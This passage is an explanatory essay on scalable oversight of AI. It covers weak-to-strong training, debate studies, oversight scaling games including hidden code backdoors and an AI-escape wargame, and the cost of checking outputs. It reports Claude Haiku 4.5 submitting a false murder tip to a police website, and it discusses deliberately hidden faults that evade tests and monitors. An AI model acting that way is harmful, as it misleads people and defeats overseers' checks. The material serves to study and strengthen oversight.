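Genetic experts can usually classify a variant if they have enough time and evidence. AI researchers also worry about tasks that no person can judge well. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied a stand-in for this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a weak model on correct answers.
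2. The weak model labelled new questions and made some mistakes.
3. They trained a stronger model on those labels.
4. They compared the result with the weak model and with the same strong model trained on correct answers.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

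Suppose the weak model scores 60%, while the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 81% when trained on the weak model's labels. With the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 21 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 70% of the gap.

When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This required changing the training method to encourage GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. Training on weak labels worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. On that task, ordinary training without the change recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

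The researchers' explanation is that the strong model already has much of the knowledge the task requires, and the labels mainly need to draw it out. This works best if the labels' mistakes look random. If the supervisor repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, the strong model can learn it as part of the task. The same can happen to a variant predictor trained on ClinVar when laboratories have misjudged a whole class of variants.

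Later theory supports this concern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the strong model's errors. These limits imply that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels makes the strong model reproduce the weak model's errors. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that the strong model can outperform the weak model by at least the amount they disagree. This proof depends on certain assumptions, so an overseer who sees disagreement still has to know whether those assumptions hold.

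*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to avoid bad labels by having the strong model identify which questions it needs labels for. The method did well in all the paper's experiments, but the strong and weak models differed only in size. The paper also warns that the component that judges what the strong model knows may become unreliable if a future model is deceptive. The third condition is weaker if a model's own estimate of its knowledge determines when it is supervised.

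*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses mathematically how weak labels can bring out knowledge that a strong model already has. Its proofs cover only part of the training of a simple network, and it leaves transformers, the design behind current language models, to future work. Developers still have no guarantee they could rely on when supervising a real model on a task where people can't check the answers.

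### Debate between models

Another proposal, from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, is to have two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Even if the judge can't solve the problem alone, it may be able to recognise which side has found a flaw in the other's argument. Most experiments compare this method, called debate, with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

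Carro and colleagues prepared 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements, with three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

| Judge | Before | After | P value |
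|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and with about 100 judges per experiment, the margin of error on the 57.6% figure is roughly ±10 points. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

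*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain on claims about COVID-19, where debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. An AI judge can therefore be more accurate than a person, although Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing from debate.

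The comparison with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. Carro and colleagues had the consultant argue for each of the two statements in turn, so it defended the false one half of the time. In practice, a person would consult a model that gives the answer it rates best. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this tougher comparison with human judges, and none of the oversight methods it tested did better overall than consulting the model. The tests covered only simple methods and questions with two answers, so a better design might still succeed.

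Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

Debate improved the judge's score over consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. The score was the average of F1 for correct solutions and F1 for incorrect ones. For example, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, but its score as a judge was 14 points higher when Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as critic. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7–10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting correct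 ones hardly changed.

In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions. The judges also checked the solutions less often after a critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before relying on debate. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

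The rebuttals added no measurable benefit. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources, so it is more practical for tasks such as code review.

### How oversight scales with ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the supervised model becomes stronger than its supervisor. They had language models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to stop or expose the other. Every pair of models played, and the win rates gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of rating used in chess. With ratings G for the guard and H for its opponent,

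probability that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Each rating applies to one role in one game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat below some minimum level of ability, then rise in a straight line, and level off once models had mastered the game. They found this pattern in a simple counting game.

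They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. Suppose a guard is evenly matched with an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher, and that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
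|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. Adding more makes each step safer but creates more chances to fail. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a model that passes one step can be fully trusted in the next. An unnoticed fault in the first step could make every later success meaningless.

For the four games, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points:

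| Game | What the guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as guards, mainly because they more often produced a working hidden fault, not because their faults were harder to notice.

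The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were following instructions to play a role, many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, and no people acted as guards. Current models are also stronger than those in the study. The more useful finding is that the balance between overseer and opponent differs from task to task, so a success rate measured on one task is not a reliable guide to another.

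### What a check costs

Uses of AI differ greatly in how much work it takes to find out whether an output is right:

| AI output | How people find out whether it is right | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A small, trusted program verifies every step | People must confirm that the formal statement says what they meant |
| Report of a software flaw | A specialist reproduces the flaw, and the maintainer assesses it | Experts' time |
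| Rare harmful action | Someone has to find it among ordinary actions | Rarity and gaps in the records |

When a program can check an AI's proofs, the number of proofs hardly matters. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof or whether the AI is trustworthy. Someone still has to read the statement the AI proved, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. Genetics has nothing comparable, because no program can confirm that a variant causes disease.

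Software flaws are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than rare harmful actions. A specialist can often reproduce a flaw, but this takes time, and the maintainer must then write and release a fix. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that the company is "bottlenecked" by its human capacity to validate findings. According to Poireault, Anthropic's ledger in November 2026 listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes, 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws. By either count, the great majority of reported flaws had no recorded fix.

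The backlog is also growing. According to VulnCheck, between 8 September and 2 November 2026, Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings, or about 215 a day, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. If a finding waits long enough, someone else may report the same flaw first, which partly wastes the work of checking it.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a new service that lets maintainers sign up for reports that no person has reviewed. Maintainers get these reports sooner because they don't wait for review at Anthropic, but they then have to sort real flaws from false ones themselves. A laboratory that sent every raw REVEL score to patients' doctors would similarly shift its work to the doctors.

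Rare harmful actions are the hardest to check because nobody knows where to look. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's tip records listed the message as spam and that it never reached the police. The police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, 81 days after the event.

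Random checks would have little chance of finding such cases. After the security incidents described above, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did and found only the four incidents it already knew about. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, an auditor would need to check about 254 million transcripts at random, more than half of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident.

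Anthropic instead filtered transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four 5% of the time. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the incidents because it left out some of the tests that had internet access. Claude may also share blind spots with the Claude models whose behaviour it reviews. Auditors could learn more by planting realistic examples in the records, including kinds that the filter's designers hadn't thought of, and counting how many the search finds.

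### A worked transfer: evidence points for AI code review

The methods used for genetic variants carry over fairly well to code review, because tests provide evidence from outside the model, some faults are discovered later, and a reviewer can hold back a doubtful change. The numbers below are invented to show how a scheme could work.

Suppose an AI system writes changes to a company's software, and 10% of them contain a serious fault. For each change, the company runs automated tests, asks a second model to look for faults, and may ask a person to review it. It first measures how often each result occurs for changes that it knows to be faulty or sound. The likelihood ratios and points follow from these rates as they do for variants, with the points rounded towards zero:

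| Result | Faulty changes | Sound changes | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail | 60% | 5% | 12 | 3 |
| Tests pass | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | −1 |
| Second model objects | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 1 |
| Second model finds no fault | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | −1 |
| Person rejects | 80% | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| Person approves | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | −2 |

If all three checks go against a change, it scores 6 points and the company rejects it. If the tests pass but the second model reports a fault, the score is 0. The change is then about as likely to have a serious fault as it was before the checks, so a person reviews it. If the tests pass and the second model reports no fault, the score is −2, and the chance of a serious fault is 1.7% if the two checks' errors are independent. A company might accept that risk for a change to a web page's layout but not for one to its payment system.

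The company can easily measure the weights for tests and the second model, because it can rerun both on old changes. For faulty examples, it can use changes that programmers later had to repair and changes in which it has planted faults. For sound examples, it can use changes that have worked for years, though some may contain undiscovered faults. Measuring the weight for people takes more work, because reviewers have to spend time checking changes without knowing which contain planted faults.

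The share of faulty changes is harder to measure than the weights, and it will differ between spelling corrections and new login systems. The company can estimate the share for each type of change by thoroughly reviewing a random sample. It should remeasure the weights whenever it replaces either model, because Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic that helps one judge may not help another.

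**Dependence between the checks.** If all three checks approve a change and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a serious fault is

1/9 × (0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0039

in odds, or about 0.4%. But suppose the AI misunderstood what the program was supposed to do and also wrote the tests. The tests will then pass for the same reason that the code is wrong, and a second model with similar training may share the misunderstanding. A person who sees that both checks have approved the change may read it less carefully.

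Suppose the second model misses 75% of the faulty changes that pass the tests, instead of 30%, and people miss 50% of those that get past both, instead of 20%. The three checks together then miss 15% of faulty changes instead of 2.4%. Among 100,000 changes approved by all three, about 2,400 would have a serious fault, six times the 400 expected from the points.

This is the double counting that the ACMG/AMP rules try to prevent, and the company can measure it directly by running 200 faulty changes through all three checks in the usual order and counting how many pass. About 5 should pass if the checks make independent mistakes, but about 30 would pass with the shared mistakes in this example. The company can then assign points to the whole combination of results instead of adding up separate points for each check. To reduce the dependence, it can have people write the tests from the original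 requirements, use a second model from another developer, and hide that model's opinion from the reviewer until the reviewer has decided. If the reviewer reads the second model's reasons, those need checking too, since language models often gave wrong explanations for correct evidence codes.

These measurements would not cover a model that hides faults on purpose. In the Backdoor Code game, a hidden fault counted only if the program still passed its original tests. For such faults, passing the tests has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should get no points, but the table would give it −1. The second model's weight could also be wrong, because accidental mistakes are poor controls for deliberately hidden faults. A company worried about both kinds would need separate controls and weights for each, much as geneticists calibrate a predictor separately for genes where it behaves differently.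 The company would have few real examples of deliberate faults to calibrate on, and planted ones might be easier to find than those a stronger model could write.
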